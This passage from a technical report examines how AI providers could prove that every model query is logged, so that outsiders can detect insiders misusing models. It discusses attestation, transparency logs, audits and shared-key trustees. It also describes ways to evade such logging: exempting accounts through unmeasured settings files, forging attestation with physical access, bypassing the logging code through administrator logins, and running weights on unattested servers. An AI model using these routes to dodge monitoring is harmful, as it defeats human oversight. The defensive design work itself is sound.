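This is more than one such log can handle, even if each query created only one record and queries arrived at a steady rate. The protocol above creates two records, one for the query and one for the answer. The true number of queries could also be higher. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026), a paper on auditing AI services, says that a large service may process billions a day.

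| Queries a day | Queries a second | Logs needed, one record per query | Logs needed, two records per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 million | 880 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 million | 1,157 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 11,574 | 14 | 27 |

The logging load is probably manageable. CORDE's log used three small virtual machines, each with two processor cores for the log software, and a large AI company could run many more. Shiina and colleagues propose giving each tenant, such as a business customer, its own log. For query logging, auditors would then need a complete list of the logs, and a provider might try to leave one off.

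Batching could reduce the number of logs needed. A program in front of the log could collect all the queries that arrive within 50 ms, build a Merkle tree from them, and send only the root to the log. The log would then receive 20 records a second, however many queries the service handled. Each query would wait up to 50 ms longer, and the inclusion proof would need a few more hashes. Clients would also have to verify the collecting program, because it could leave queries out.

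Storage is a smaller problem. At one kilobyte each, 100 million records a day take up about 100 gigabytes, or 37 terabytes a year. Long queries would need more space.

### Are signed receipts enough without attestation?

Attesting a whole server takes a lot of work, so a provider might prefer to give customers signed receipts alone. In Guan's AEX, which needs no special hardware, the provider or another party that the client trusts signs a statement linking a hash of the request to a hash of the answer. A client can require this statement, and a service that cannot supply it should then return an error. If a transparency log also recorded the statement and signed a confirmation, the client would have a log receipt. But Guan acknowledges that if the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer made the statement.

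Wang and Tian attest only a gateway, a service such as OpenRouter that passes customers' queries to various model providers. Their program runs in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and follows rules that the client has approved. After each answer, it signs a record of the provider it used, the expected charge and a hash of the answer. When requests were sent one at a time, this added 0.44 ms of latency at the 95th percentile. The gateway's operator stores the records and can withhold them, so Wang and Tian do not claim that the log is complete. The model providers are not attested, and their staff could use a model without going through the gateway.

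A signed receipt can still be enough for a customer's own query. If the log lacks the matching record, the receipt is evidence against the log, so attesting the server adds little. The customer has no receipts for other people's queries and does not know which records to look for.

#### Finding missing receipts

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a billing system that can detect some missing records. It is for services in which an agent program calls a model through a broker, which chooses a provider to run the model. Whenever one party hands a call to the next, both sign a record of the handoff and keep a copy. An auditor then checks that the calls providers accepted match the receipts behind the customer's bill one to one. If the broker leaves out a receipt, the provider can send its copy of the signed record directly to the auditor.

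Du and colleagues tested the system with 1,600 attempts to cheat using valid signatures, and the auditor rejected all of them. The system added 54–66 ms of processing per request while the service was running, and the audit afterwards took additional time.

The method works only if someone is willing to reveal the missing call. When the agent program and the broker worked together to hide calls, the audit accepted the false evidence in all 500 trials. It did the same when the provider joined them and all three gave consistent accounts. An executive's use of the company's own model probably resembles these cases, because the same company sends the query and answers it. If the people on both ends agree to keep no receipt, no outsider has a copy to show.

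#### Random audits

An auditor could instead test the service with queries of its own. IMMACULATE does this to check whether a provider is secretly running a cheaper model or charging for tokens it did not produce. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and, after receiving an answer, asks the provider to prove that it ran the right model. Producing each proof takes 400–900 times as long as answering the query, but the provider needs so few proofs that the service slows by about 1% or less.

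Guo and colleagues give an example in which the provider cheats on 10% of queries and each audit has a 1% chance of recognising a dishonest answer. A single audit then fails to catch the provider with probability:

1 − 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.999

After about 3,000 audits, the provider's chance of escaping is 0.999^3000, or roughly 5%.

The same idea could work for logging, although IMMACULATE does not check logs. The auditor would send queries and look for them in the log. A missing record is obvious, so 29 queries would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that left out a random 10% of all queries. If the provider left out one query in a million, the auditor would need about three million queries for the same chance.

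However, a provider protecting its executives could log everything from customers and auditors and skip only a few internal accounts. Random audits would never find this, no matter how many queries the auditor sent. Guo and colleagues assume that cheating has to be common to be worthwhile. That is reasonable for a provider trying to save money, but a group planning a coup might need to hide only a few hundred queries.

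#### Why attestation covers other people's queries

| Method | What needs attestation | Evidence about the client's own query | Evidence about other people's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan's AEX | Nothing | Signed link between query and answer | None |
| Wang and Tian's gateway | The gateway | Signed record of provider, charge and answer | None, because the operator can withhold records |
| TokenProv, from Du and colleagues | Nothing for the signed handoffs | Signatures from both sides of each handoff | Only if someone with a copy comes forward |
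| Random log checks, adapted from Guo and colleagues | Nothing | A record in the log, if the auditor sent the query | Statistical, and useless against exempt accounts |
| Attested server with mandatory logging | The server; the log needs a TEE or outside witnesses | Log receipt and inclusion proof | Covers every query to that server, if the code has no exceptions |

On an attested server, adding code that skipped the log for five executives would change the measurement. The provider might instead put the five names in a settings file that the server reads after it starts. If the measurement did not cover that file, it would stay the same and clients would not notice the exemption. Therefore, either the approved program must not allow accounts to be exempted, or the measurement must cover the settings.

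## What does the client still have to take on trust?

Even if the measurement covers the settings file, it is still only a hash. If the provider keeps its program secret, attestation shows only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*). The client then has to trust whoever supplied the reference value. This would normally be the provider, which could publish the value for a program that exempts some queries from logging.

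The client also has to trust the companies that certify the hardware, and anyone who can physically reach it.

### Publishing the source code

The most direct remedy is for the provider to publish the server's source code. But the processor measures the compiled program, so anyone reading the source also needs to confirm that the program was compiled from it. A reproducible build makes this possible because, as AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* explains, the same source code and dependencies always produce an identical program. An outsider can then compile the published source, compute the measurement, and compare it with the one the server reports.

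Reproducing the hash from source code is difficult because a timestamp or a slightly different compiler can change it. Ron and Monperrus (2026) point out in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* that the outsider has to match the original build tools and environment and run the build again. This is possible, though. *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, analyzes reproducible builds of protected programs from the messaging service Signal and from MobileCoin, and shows how to build such programs with Nix, a tool that pins the version of every dependency.

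Large AI companies publish less than this. When *OpenPcc* compared designs for private AI services, Google and Anthropic had published neither the source code nor the compiled programs for theirs. Apple publishes its server images, but only part of the source code.

A provider could publish the logging code without giving away its model. Imamura sketches a service with an open-source server program and secret weights. The server hashes the weights and includes the hash in its attestation evidence, so a client can tell if someone has swapped them. The provider might still object that rivals would copy its serving software, which affects the cost of running the model.

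### Hiring an auditor

A provider that wants to keep its code private could show it to an auditor, who would then tell customers that a particular hash belongs to a program that logs every query. A review of Google's Private AI Compute gives an idea of the work involved. Google hired the security firm NCC Group, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including 15 on writing the public summary. They reported 11 findings and rated none of them above medium risk.

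The consultants still had to take some things on trust. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform under Google's CPU servers. The consultants lacked the permissions to test whether a crash would expose users' data, so they watched over a screen share as Google's staff crashed the programs. Google also told them that only three programs handled unprotected user data, which they had no feasible way to confirm. An auditor of query logging would have a similar problem, because it would be hard to rule out that some other program could send queries to the model.

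An auditor's statement also goes out of date. The technical review of Private AI Compute ran from April to September 2025, and a service updated weekly would have changed about 20 times in that period. The auditor could save time by reading only the changes, but a change almost anywhere in the server might let queries bypass the log.

### Testing secret code inside a TEE

Imamura, of Acompany, which developed CORDE, proposes replacing the human auditor with an auditing program that clients can verify through remote attestation. The program would test the secret source code inside a TEE and sign the results. It would work alongside an attested builder, which compiles source code inside a TEE and signs a statement of what it produced. The idea of an attested builder comes from *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2025).

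Applied to a logging server, the process would run as follows:

1. The provider gives its source code to the builder and the auditing program. The builder signs a certificate linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the compiled program. The auditing program signs one linking the same source hash to the test results.
2. The provider installs the compiled program on its server.
3. The provider sends both certificates to the client.
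4. The client attests the server and obtains its measurement.
5. The client checks the builder's certificate. To do this, it works out the builder's own measurement from the builder's public code, and verifies the hardware's signature.
6. The client checks the auditing program's certificate in the same way.
7. The client confirms that both certificates name the same source code and build settings, and that the measurement in the builder's certificate matches the server's.

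If all this succeeds, the client knows, without seeing the source code, that the server is running a program compiled from code that produced those test results. Somebody still has to read the code of the builder and the auditing program, but many companies could share these two programs, which would probably change much less often than an AI server.

#### What would the tests have to show?

For query logging, the tests would have to show that the program cannot answer a query without running the logging code. CORDE's search for ways to bypass its recording function is roughly this kind of test, but it doesn't cover the software that runs the model. The idea that such a test could certify query logging is an inference, and nobody appears to have tried it.

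The strength of the certificate depends on the kind of test. A checked mathematical proof can establish that the source code has a property, given the proof's stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many unusual inputs, shows only that nothing went wrong during that run.

The provider also chooses which certificates to show. It could run 20 audits and present only the one that its program passed. Imamura therefore recommends that clients specify the tests and settings they require. For query logging, customers or a regulator would have to agree on a test before providers started producing certificates.

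Imamura's prototype is far from that. It runs inside Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. It takes a Python script, checks its syntax, scans it for common security mistakes with a tool called Bandit, and produces a signed audit certificate. A clean result from Bandit would not show whether a program logs queries. The prototype also doesn't cover the client's side of the process.

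The builder is closer to practical use. Hugenroth and colleagues used theirs to compile complex projects, including the compiler Clang, without changing the source code or build scripts. Ron and Monperrus's alternative produces a mathematical proof that a given compiler turned the source into the program, so the client doesn't have to trust a TEE for that step. They tested it with the C compiler ChibiCC on 200 synthetic programs, among others. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for large builds because the resources they require grow with the complexity of the computation.

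#### Testing a model in the same way

The confusingly similar *Attestable Audits* applies the idea to AI models. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, wanted users to be able to check that the model answering them had achieved a certain score on a safety test. Their protocol has three stages:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the provider compresses it inside one, which certifies that the small version came from the large one.
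2. The provider loads the model into a TEE and the auditor loads the test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the signed score in a transparency log.
3. When a user sends a query, a TEE checks that it has loaded the tested model. It returns the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the query, the answer and the score.

This would certify the model, not the logging. The design deliberately keeps no record of users' queries, running each session in a fresh virtual machine without permanent storage. But it does show that an outsider can test something secret and that a user can later connect the test result to a particular answer.

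The prototype ran a compressed version of the small model Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Nitro Enclave | Ordinary CPU server | GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

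Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that number compares the ordinary CPU server with the GPU. By their own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much:

5.80 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 48

The enclave causes only a small part of the slowdown, since the ordinary CPU server was almost as slow. Protected GPUs should remove most of it, as later benchmarks found losses of a few percent. The GPU was more accurate because it ran the uncompressed model.

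### Keeping up with updates

AI companies change their server software often, and every change produces a new measurement. The three approaches handle this differently:

| Approach | Does the source stay secret? | What has to happen after an update? |
|---|---|---|
| Published source with a reproducible build | No | Outsiders rebuild the program, which a script can do, and read the changes |
| Human auditor | Yes, except from the auditor | The auditor reviews the changes and vouches for the new hash |
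| Attested builder and auditing program | Yes | The provider runs both programs again and sends out new certificates |

The attested programs look most practical for a service that updates weekly, provided someone develops a good automatic test for logging. Until then, published source code would give customers better evidence, although they would depend on volunteers or paid reviewers to keep reading it.

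When someone finds a serious flaw in a TEE, the chip maker issues a fix and revokes its approval of the old version. Certificates made on the old version then stop working, so the provider has to run the builder and the auditing program again. If the new build has a different measurement, the provider also has to reinstall the server. Imamura notes that a reproducible build avoids the reinstallation, because the rebuilt program is identical.

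None of the approaches automatically covers code that the server loads later, such as a shared library on its disk, so the virtual machine's attestation has to cover those files separately.

### What does a public log of releases add?

A provider could give most customers an honest version of its server and a few customers a different one, each with its own reference value. A public transparency log of releases makes this harder to hide. It contains hashes of software rather than users' queries, and clients refuse any server whose measurement isn't in it. The provider can still release a version that doesn't log queries, but everyone can see that a new version exists, and its entry remains as evidence.

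The log can also hold other people's statements about each release. In the Code Transparency Service that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues proposed, as Imamura describes it, developers and reviewers register signed claims about source code, builds and reviews, and get receipts for them. A client could require a claim from a particular auditor before accepting a new version, but registering a claim does not establish that it is true.

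Google already publishes the hashes of Private AI Compute's programs in a ledger before the programs handle users' requests, according to its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). But outsiders can't tell from a new hash what changed. Anderson and colleagues found that an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to check the programs against the records. They also could not tell whether some programs relied on configuration files that the ledger did not cover. A logging service could hide a list of exempt accounts in such a file. In November 2025, Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

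### Who certifies the hardware?

Intel and AMD each certify the attestation keys in their own processors, and NVIDIA certifies those in its GPUs. A client using a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 must therefore trust both Intel and NVIDIA. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) observes that a TEE moves the client's trust from the AI provider's honesty to the hardware maker's integrity.

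For query logging, trusting the chip maker seems better than trusting the provider. A chip maker has little reason to help another company's executives hide their queries, and doing so would risk its reputation with all its other customers. The client still has to trust that the chip maker keeps its signing keys safe and promptly revokes compromised ones.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on several makers' hardware, so that each user can decide which result to believe. But a flaw in any one of the TEEs could then expose the model or the test. The approach would also do little for query logging, because a live query normally runs on one server and the client has to trust that server's hardware.

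With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the cloud host is also the certifier. The enclaves rely on Amazon's own hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, and their users have to trust Amazon as the hardware vendor. If an independent AI company rented these servers, Amazon would be both the host and the root of trust, and the company whose executives the logging is supposed to expose would hold neither role.

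### When the provider certifies its own servers

The evidence is much weaker if the AI provider is also the root of trust. Apple runs Private Cloud Compute on hardware it designed. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, written the week Apple announced the service in 2024, praises its security design but warns that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys".

*OpenPcc* criticizes Apple and Google for each operating both the service and the hardware root of trust. Its comparison table contradicts this in Google's case, because it gives Google full marks for keeping the two separate and Apple none.

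Google's documents mostly support the criticism in the text. The servers that receive and route queries run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, so part of the system has a root of trust outside Google. But the model runs on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs, and their root of trust is Titan, Google's security chip. Google describes this attestation as "internal-facing". Its systems compare the measurements with internal reference values and give an approved server a secret key. The user's device then checks only that the server controls the key.

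Even AMD's involvement gives the user little evidence independent of Google. According to Anderson and colleagues, the user's device comes with a public key for the service. Another Google system guards the matching private key and releases nothing until Borg Prime, Google's central control system, has approved the server's attestation. Google could make Borg Prime approve a modified server, and the user's device would accept that server.

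Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against rogue employees, because no single insider should be able to compromise the main components. But they accept that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data, and that this is unavoidable when the same company designs the chips. If Google used this design to prove that it logs queries, it could presumably approve a server that did not log them. Customers would therefore have some protection against a lone administrator but little against an order from the company's leadership.

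This limits where the proposal could work, because some frontier models run on chips other than NVIDIA's. Google serves its Gemini models on TPUs, and its *Private AI Compute* announcement advertises "one integrated Google tech stack" as an advantage. It is unclear whether other AI chips, such as Amazon's Trainium or AMD's Instinct, offer attestation that outsiders can check as they can NVIDIA's. A company that ran the same model on several kinds of chip might be able to prove logging for only some of its servers.

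### When the provider owns the building

The TEE.fail research showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can forge its attestation reports. Imamura notes that the attack is cheap. A forged report could contain the measurement of the approved logging program while the server ran something else. The client's check would pass, and would probably keep passing until the chip maker learned of the problem and revoked the key.

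Physical attacks have weakened earlier assumptions. Schnabl and colleagues, for instance, relied on encrypted memory to keep out attackers with physical access. Imamura excludes physical attacks from the security analysis and discusses them separately as a practical limit.

Companies differ in what they promise:

- NVIDIA's published design for protected AI data centres treats the host's operating system and the cloud provider as untrusted, and aims to stop them from reading a program's memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes flaws in the program itself, attacks that shut it down, and the security of networks and storage outside the enclave. A mistake in the logging code would be one of these excluded flaws.
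- Apple goes further on physical security. According to Trail of Bits, its threat model includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server.
- Google says that it hardens its servers against physical theft of data, and that the security of its data centres keeps malicious attackers out.

Guards and locked doors protect servers well against a burglar or a curious technician, but not against the provider, because the guards work for it. The provider's leaders could have someone open a server and work on it for weeks without any customer knowing. One compromised server might be enough if the attacker could use its key to sign false reports for other machines.

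A provider that wants to use the model in secret can do so more easily on a spare machine without attestation. Physical access therefore matters most if the provider wants to stop logging on the servers that customers check.

Imamura argues that a party with a reason to cheat should not have physical access to the hardware, even though TEEs are supposed to protect against an untrustworthy operator. Imamura proposes that a neutral company host the attested builder and auditing program. Cloud companies are natural candidates because they tightly control access to their data centres and often keep the locations secret.

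Neutral hosting is easy enough for two programs that run once per release. The idea of extending it to the servers that run the model is inferred from Imamura's argument, and doing so would be far more expensive for a company that has built its own data centres. If a provider rents its servers, its executives would already need help from the hosting company's staff to tamper with the machines. The hosting company might not be entirely neutral, since a large AI company is a valuable customer.

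## Who could read the log?

Even a complete log won't expose a suspect unless someone else can read it. But anyone who can read a log of full prompts can also read customers' legal advice, medical records and unreleased software. Logging only hashes of the prompts would protect these secrets, but an investigator would then learn only that someone had queried the model.

### What a record can contain

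Anthropic already gives business customers records of how their staff use some of its products. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, each session record contains the prompts, the responses and the content of calls to outside tools, along with the user's verified ID and email address, the organisation's ID and timestamps. An investigator or a thief with such a record could read a plan and identify its author.

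A record can also be a single signed hash. OpenGradient's *Private inference* describes a service that gives customers private access to models from several AI companies. Its TEE signs this value for every answer:

H(hash of request ‖ hash of answer ‖ time)

Customers can use the signature to prove that an answer came from the attested server. If the signature were used as a log record, which is not its purpose, it would reveal nothing about the text and would not name the user.

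Between these extremes, a record can describe a query without quoting it. Under *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, an AI system logs each request as an attempt and then logs exactly one outcome (a refusal, an answer or an error). If the records also named the account, an investigator might notice that one account received 40 refusals in an hour and then an answer. Requiring one outcome per attempt would expose a missing outcome, but not an attempt the system never logged. The records would reveal less about a company's internal models, because some of them rarely refuse.

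### Four ways to keep the log

The table compares four designs. Its last column is an inference, because companies built the existing systems to protect or monitor their customers, not to monitor their own executives.

| Design | What an investigator could learn | What a thief could steal | If the provider's leaders are the suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider holds the full text | Everything, if the provider cooperates or a court orders it to | Every stored prompt and answer | They control the evidence |
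| Each customer holds its own full text | Everything, from one customer at a time | One customer's text per break-in | Little help, because the provider holds its own staff's text |
| Encrypted text that opens only with several parties' consent | Everything, once enough parties agree | Unreadable text, unless the thief also obtains enough parts of the key | Useful, if outsiders can open it without the provider |
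| Hashes alone | When someone asked, and from which account if the record names one | Times and account names | Evidence of activity, but not of its purpose |

### When the provider holds the text

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required all prompts and answers for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be seen only by looking across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works.

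A store like this is a valuable target. A provider that answered 100 million queries a day would have 3 billion prompts and answers on its servers at any moment. Courts can also demand these records. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. Such orders are bad for users' privacy, but they would help anyone investigating the provider, since a court could order it to hand over its executives' prompts.

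#### Who at Anthropic may read the text?

Anthropic describes its threat model and privacy controls in a technical white paper and summarises the access rules in a help article. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations, but a small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example when an automated system has flagged possible harm. A "tamper-proof" log records every access, and reviewers cannot suppress or change the entries. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

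The June version of the rules, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, also promised that reviewers' tools would prevent them from exporting, copying or downloading conversations. By late July, Anthropic had removed that sentence. It may have kept the restriction, but customers have no way to tell.

Eligible customers can ask Anthropic to notify them whenever an employee reads their text. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each notice includes the time, the message ID, the employee's department and a reason, such as a safety review, but not the employee's name. Notices can take up to two business days to arrive. A customer who has kept the message IDs can work out which conversation the employee read. The service covers text sent through Anthropic's API for software developers and some use of its coding tool, but not the ordinary Claude apps.

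By November 2026, Anthropic had added a beta transparency log of these notices. Each customer has a separate log and can check its inclusion and consistency proofs on its own computers. The consistency proofs show that nobody has removed or changed an earlier entry. The proposal requires the same kind of log, but this one records employees reading customers' text rather than people using the model.

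The proofs also don't show that the log is complete. Anthropic says it has set up its internal tools to create a notice at every view, but an employee who reached the stored text without those tools might leave no trace. Anthropic's description of the system doesn't mention attestation, but Anthropic could reduce this risk through attestation-gated key release, which gives a decryption key only to a machine whose measurement is on an approved list. If the only approved program were a reading tool that logged every view, no one could read the stored text without using that tool. This is an inference, and the program would also have to keep the key from leaking.

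#### Could this catch an insider?

These controls would probably catch a reviewer who snooped on a customer. The reviewer can't edit the log, the customer receives a notice, and Anthropic's management has good reason to investigate.

They would do much less about an executive misusing the model. Access Transparency doesn't cover employees' own queries. If Anthropic kept those queries in a similar store, its leaders could still decide who was allowed to read them. The 30-day limit would be another problem. If a plot took six months and no automated system flagged it, about five months of evidence would be gone by the end.

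When a business uses Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, Amazon or Google already holds the retained data instead of Anthropic. A cloud company could presumably hold the AI provider's own prompts in the same way, which would make them harder for the provider's executives to destroy.

### When the customer holds the text

A commercial dispute led both Anthropic and OpenAI to design systems that monitor customers for misuse without storing readable text at the AI company.

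#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can keep its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Software automatically searches a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen passwords or keys. Anthropic designed this system with more than 100 customers and began an early rollout on 23 November 2026.

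In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reports more details from Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models. Customers must still keep the text for 30 days. The cloud company runs Anthropic's scanning software, which does "occasional 15-minute scans". If the software finds a potential problem, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the text.

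Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not published how long a window the software examines. An attacker might escape detection by spreading requests over a longer period. The 30-day storage rule suggests that the window is at most 30 days.

#### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system on 19 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), customers with zero data retention keep their prompts and answers on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store this data on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against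 the account. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the text with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps and has people review because US law requires it to report such material. The system is for business and API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* mentions that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

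OpenAI began the rollout in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI had planned to release a technical white paper that month, but the paper does not appear to be public. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how the system would work or handle false alarms.

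#### What attestation could add

Neither company mentions attestation in its announcement, so customers have to trust that the scanning software sends out only a short alert. If the software ran in a TEE and someone had inspected its code, a customer could verify this by checking the measurement before giving the software any text.

Attestation could also protect the AI company from a dishonest customer, who might want to replace the scanner with a program that never raised an alert. In Anthropic's system, the customer would probably need the cloud company's help to do that. But the customer controls the storage, and may be able to delete an incriminating conversation before the next scan. Attestation of the scanner would not reveal the deletion, but the scanner could detect it by comparing the stored text with a transparency log that held a hash of every prompt and was outside the customer's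 control. Neither announcement describes such a log.

#### What if the suspect holds the text?

Having the customer hold the conversation text works well when the customer is, for example, a bank and the culprit is a rogue employee or a criminal using the bank's stolen password, because the bank's security team receives the alert, has the full conversation, and wants to find the culprit.

If the bank's management is responsible, the alert goes to the people under suspicion. The AI company knows that something is wrong and could close the account, but it cannot read the conversation without the bank's consent. An investigator would probably need a court order, and the bank might have deleted the text by then.

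The design offers no independent check on a provider's own executives. When an executive uses the company's model, the company is both provider and customer, so it would store the text, hold the keys and receive the full alert. For an independent check, the text and alerts would have to go to an outside organisation instead. CORDE's user-readable records have a similar limit, because only the executive could read their own records.

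### What could an investigator do with hashes alone?

Hashes would be most useful to an investigator who could get the text from somewhere else. Suppose the log shows that an executive's account sent 300 queries to a new model over one weekend. This is suspicious, but the executive could say the queries were about a speech. If the investigator found a copy of the conversation on a colleague's laptop, they could use the hashes to check whether it was genuine.

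An investigator could also demand the text from the executive. The executive could not substitute 300 harmless questions, because finding a different text with the same hash is practically impossible. But the executive could claim to have lost the conversation, and the investigator could not use the log to disprove it. If the hashes included random numbers to prevent guessing, as in the protocol above, the investigator would need those numbers too.

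Someone who stole the hashes would not get the prompts, but the times and account names could still be revealing. A sudden increase in a law firm's queries late at night might suggest that a client was about to announce a merger.

A provider could make the log more informative by adding a category and severity to each hash, like those that OpenAI receives. A record marked "cyberattack, severe" would give an investigator a reason to demand the text, but each label would also reveal a little more to anyone who stole the log. The idea of combining hashes with these labels is an inference from Private Safety Processing.

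### Private Inference

The systems above control what happens to text after the model has answered. OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to hide the text from OpenAI while the model processes it. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing on isolated hardware, in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments".

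Private Inference is therefore the only one of these four systems whose public descriptions include attestation. It is unclear how much of the software the measurement covers, whether it includes the GPU, or whether outsiders can read the source code. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that OpenAI has not disclosed how the system works. Nothing published suggests that Private Inference attests to logging.

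Without logging, a service like this could help an insider such as an executive, because even an honest colleague with full access to the company's servers could not read the executive's prompts. OpenAI pairs Private Inference with Private Safety Processing, so an automated system might raise an alert, but the alert would go to OpenAI, where the executive might be able to have it ignored.

The same protected hardware could make a log more trustworthy. The attested program must decrypt each prompt before the model can answer it, so it could also encrypt a copy for an outside group of trustees and withhold the answer until the copy had reached the log. The provider could not read the copy or replace it with meaningless text. This is an inference from the design, and OpenAI has not proposed it.

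### Encrypted text that several parties must open

Forethought wants logs of a company's most dangerous AI capabilities to go to several trusted parties. If each received the full text, a thief would need to break into only one of them. Instead, they could each hold part of a decryption key.

A standard method for this is secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three trustees should be able to recover it. Someone draws a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as:

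y = 7 + 3x

The trustees each receive one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, so two trustees can find the key by working out where it crosses x = 0. A single point is no help, because a line can be drawn from it to any possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require more trustees, they use a curve that takes more points to determine.

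The number of trustees matters when one of them might be the suspect. Suppose there are n trustees, any k of them can open the log, and the provider controls p of them. The log needs to satisfy two conditions:

- p < k, so that the provider cannot read the log alone.
- n − p ≥ k, so that the others can read it without the provider.

With five trustees and a threshold of three, both conditions hold even if the provider controls two. But if the provider and a regulator are the only trustees and both must agree, the provider can block any investigation by refusing. The provider could also delete the encrypted text, so outsiders would also need copies of it.

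The closest existing arrangement may be Anthropic's customer-managed encryption keys. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that a business can keep an encryption key in its own cloud account and have Anthropic use it to encrypt chats and files. The cloud company records every operation that Anthropic performs with the key. That record may not show every time an employee reads a message, because Anthropic's systems keep keys in memory for short periods.

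However, Anthropic can read the text without asking the business for consent each time. It can also preserve content for an investigation by re-encrypting it under a key other than the customer's. The business receives a notice if it uses Access Transparency, but cannot veto the decision. In June 2026, Anthropic said that an employee always reviewed the content first. By November, its automated systems could start the process themselves. Anthropic has good reason to keep this power, since a customer under investigation could otherwise make the evidence unreadable by withholding its key. For the same reason, a log meant to expose the provider should not depend on a key that the provider can withhold.

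Trustees would also need to know which records to open. Reading millions of conversations to find one plot would be impractical and would defeat the purpose of encrypting them. An automated scanner could search the text inside a TEE and send the trustees the category, severity and record number of anything suspicious. The trustees could then vote on whether to open that record.

OpenAI has discussed some of the necessary technology. *Improving Safety with Privacy* (Tetali), a summary of a talk by the head of its Private Stack team, proposes using confidential computing and remote attestation to support safety checks without routine human access to users' data. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates would be especially difficult for a scanner that reports to trustees, because the trustees would have to approve each new version before it could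 read the log. If they left that decision to the provider, the provider could install a scanner that ignored queries from its own executives.

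## Does attestation constrain the provider's own staff?

Attestation constrains the provider's staff only on the servers that customers check, where an executive's queries are logged like any customer's. If the executive runs the same model on a different server, there may be no record, and customers can't tell that this has happened.

### Four routes to the model

A staff member might try to read customers' queries while an attested server is working on them. Encrypted memory keeps out someone who controls only the host. But if the approved software includes a remote login for administrators, an administrator can get in through it, and the measurement looks normal because the login is part of the approved program. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's description of its service, says it is exceptionally hard to limit what administrators do while using such a login. Apple's servers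 don't have one.

Judging by how such servers are built, an administrator who could log in remotely could probably also send questions straight to vLLM, or whichever program ran the model, without going through the logging code. An auditor would therefore need to confirm that nobody can log in, as well as that the logging code works.

Queries that staff send to the model through an attested server appear in the log like anyone else's, as long as the program has no exempt accounts. Many of these queries will come from AI agents, and one agent can start others, so each record would have to name the person who started the first agent. Otherwise an investigator might find thousands of records without being able to tell who was responsible.

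Removing the logging code from an attested server changes its measurement, and clients notice as long as they don't rely on the provider alone for the reference value they compare it with.

Staff have little reason to alter a server that customers use. They could run the model on another machine, where no customer would ask for a measurement. They would need only a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips. Attestation of the customers' servers doesn't constrain staff who do this, so any protection has to come from the company's ordinary security.

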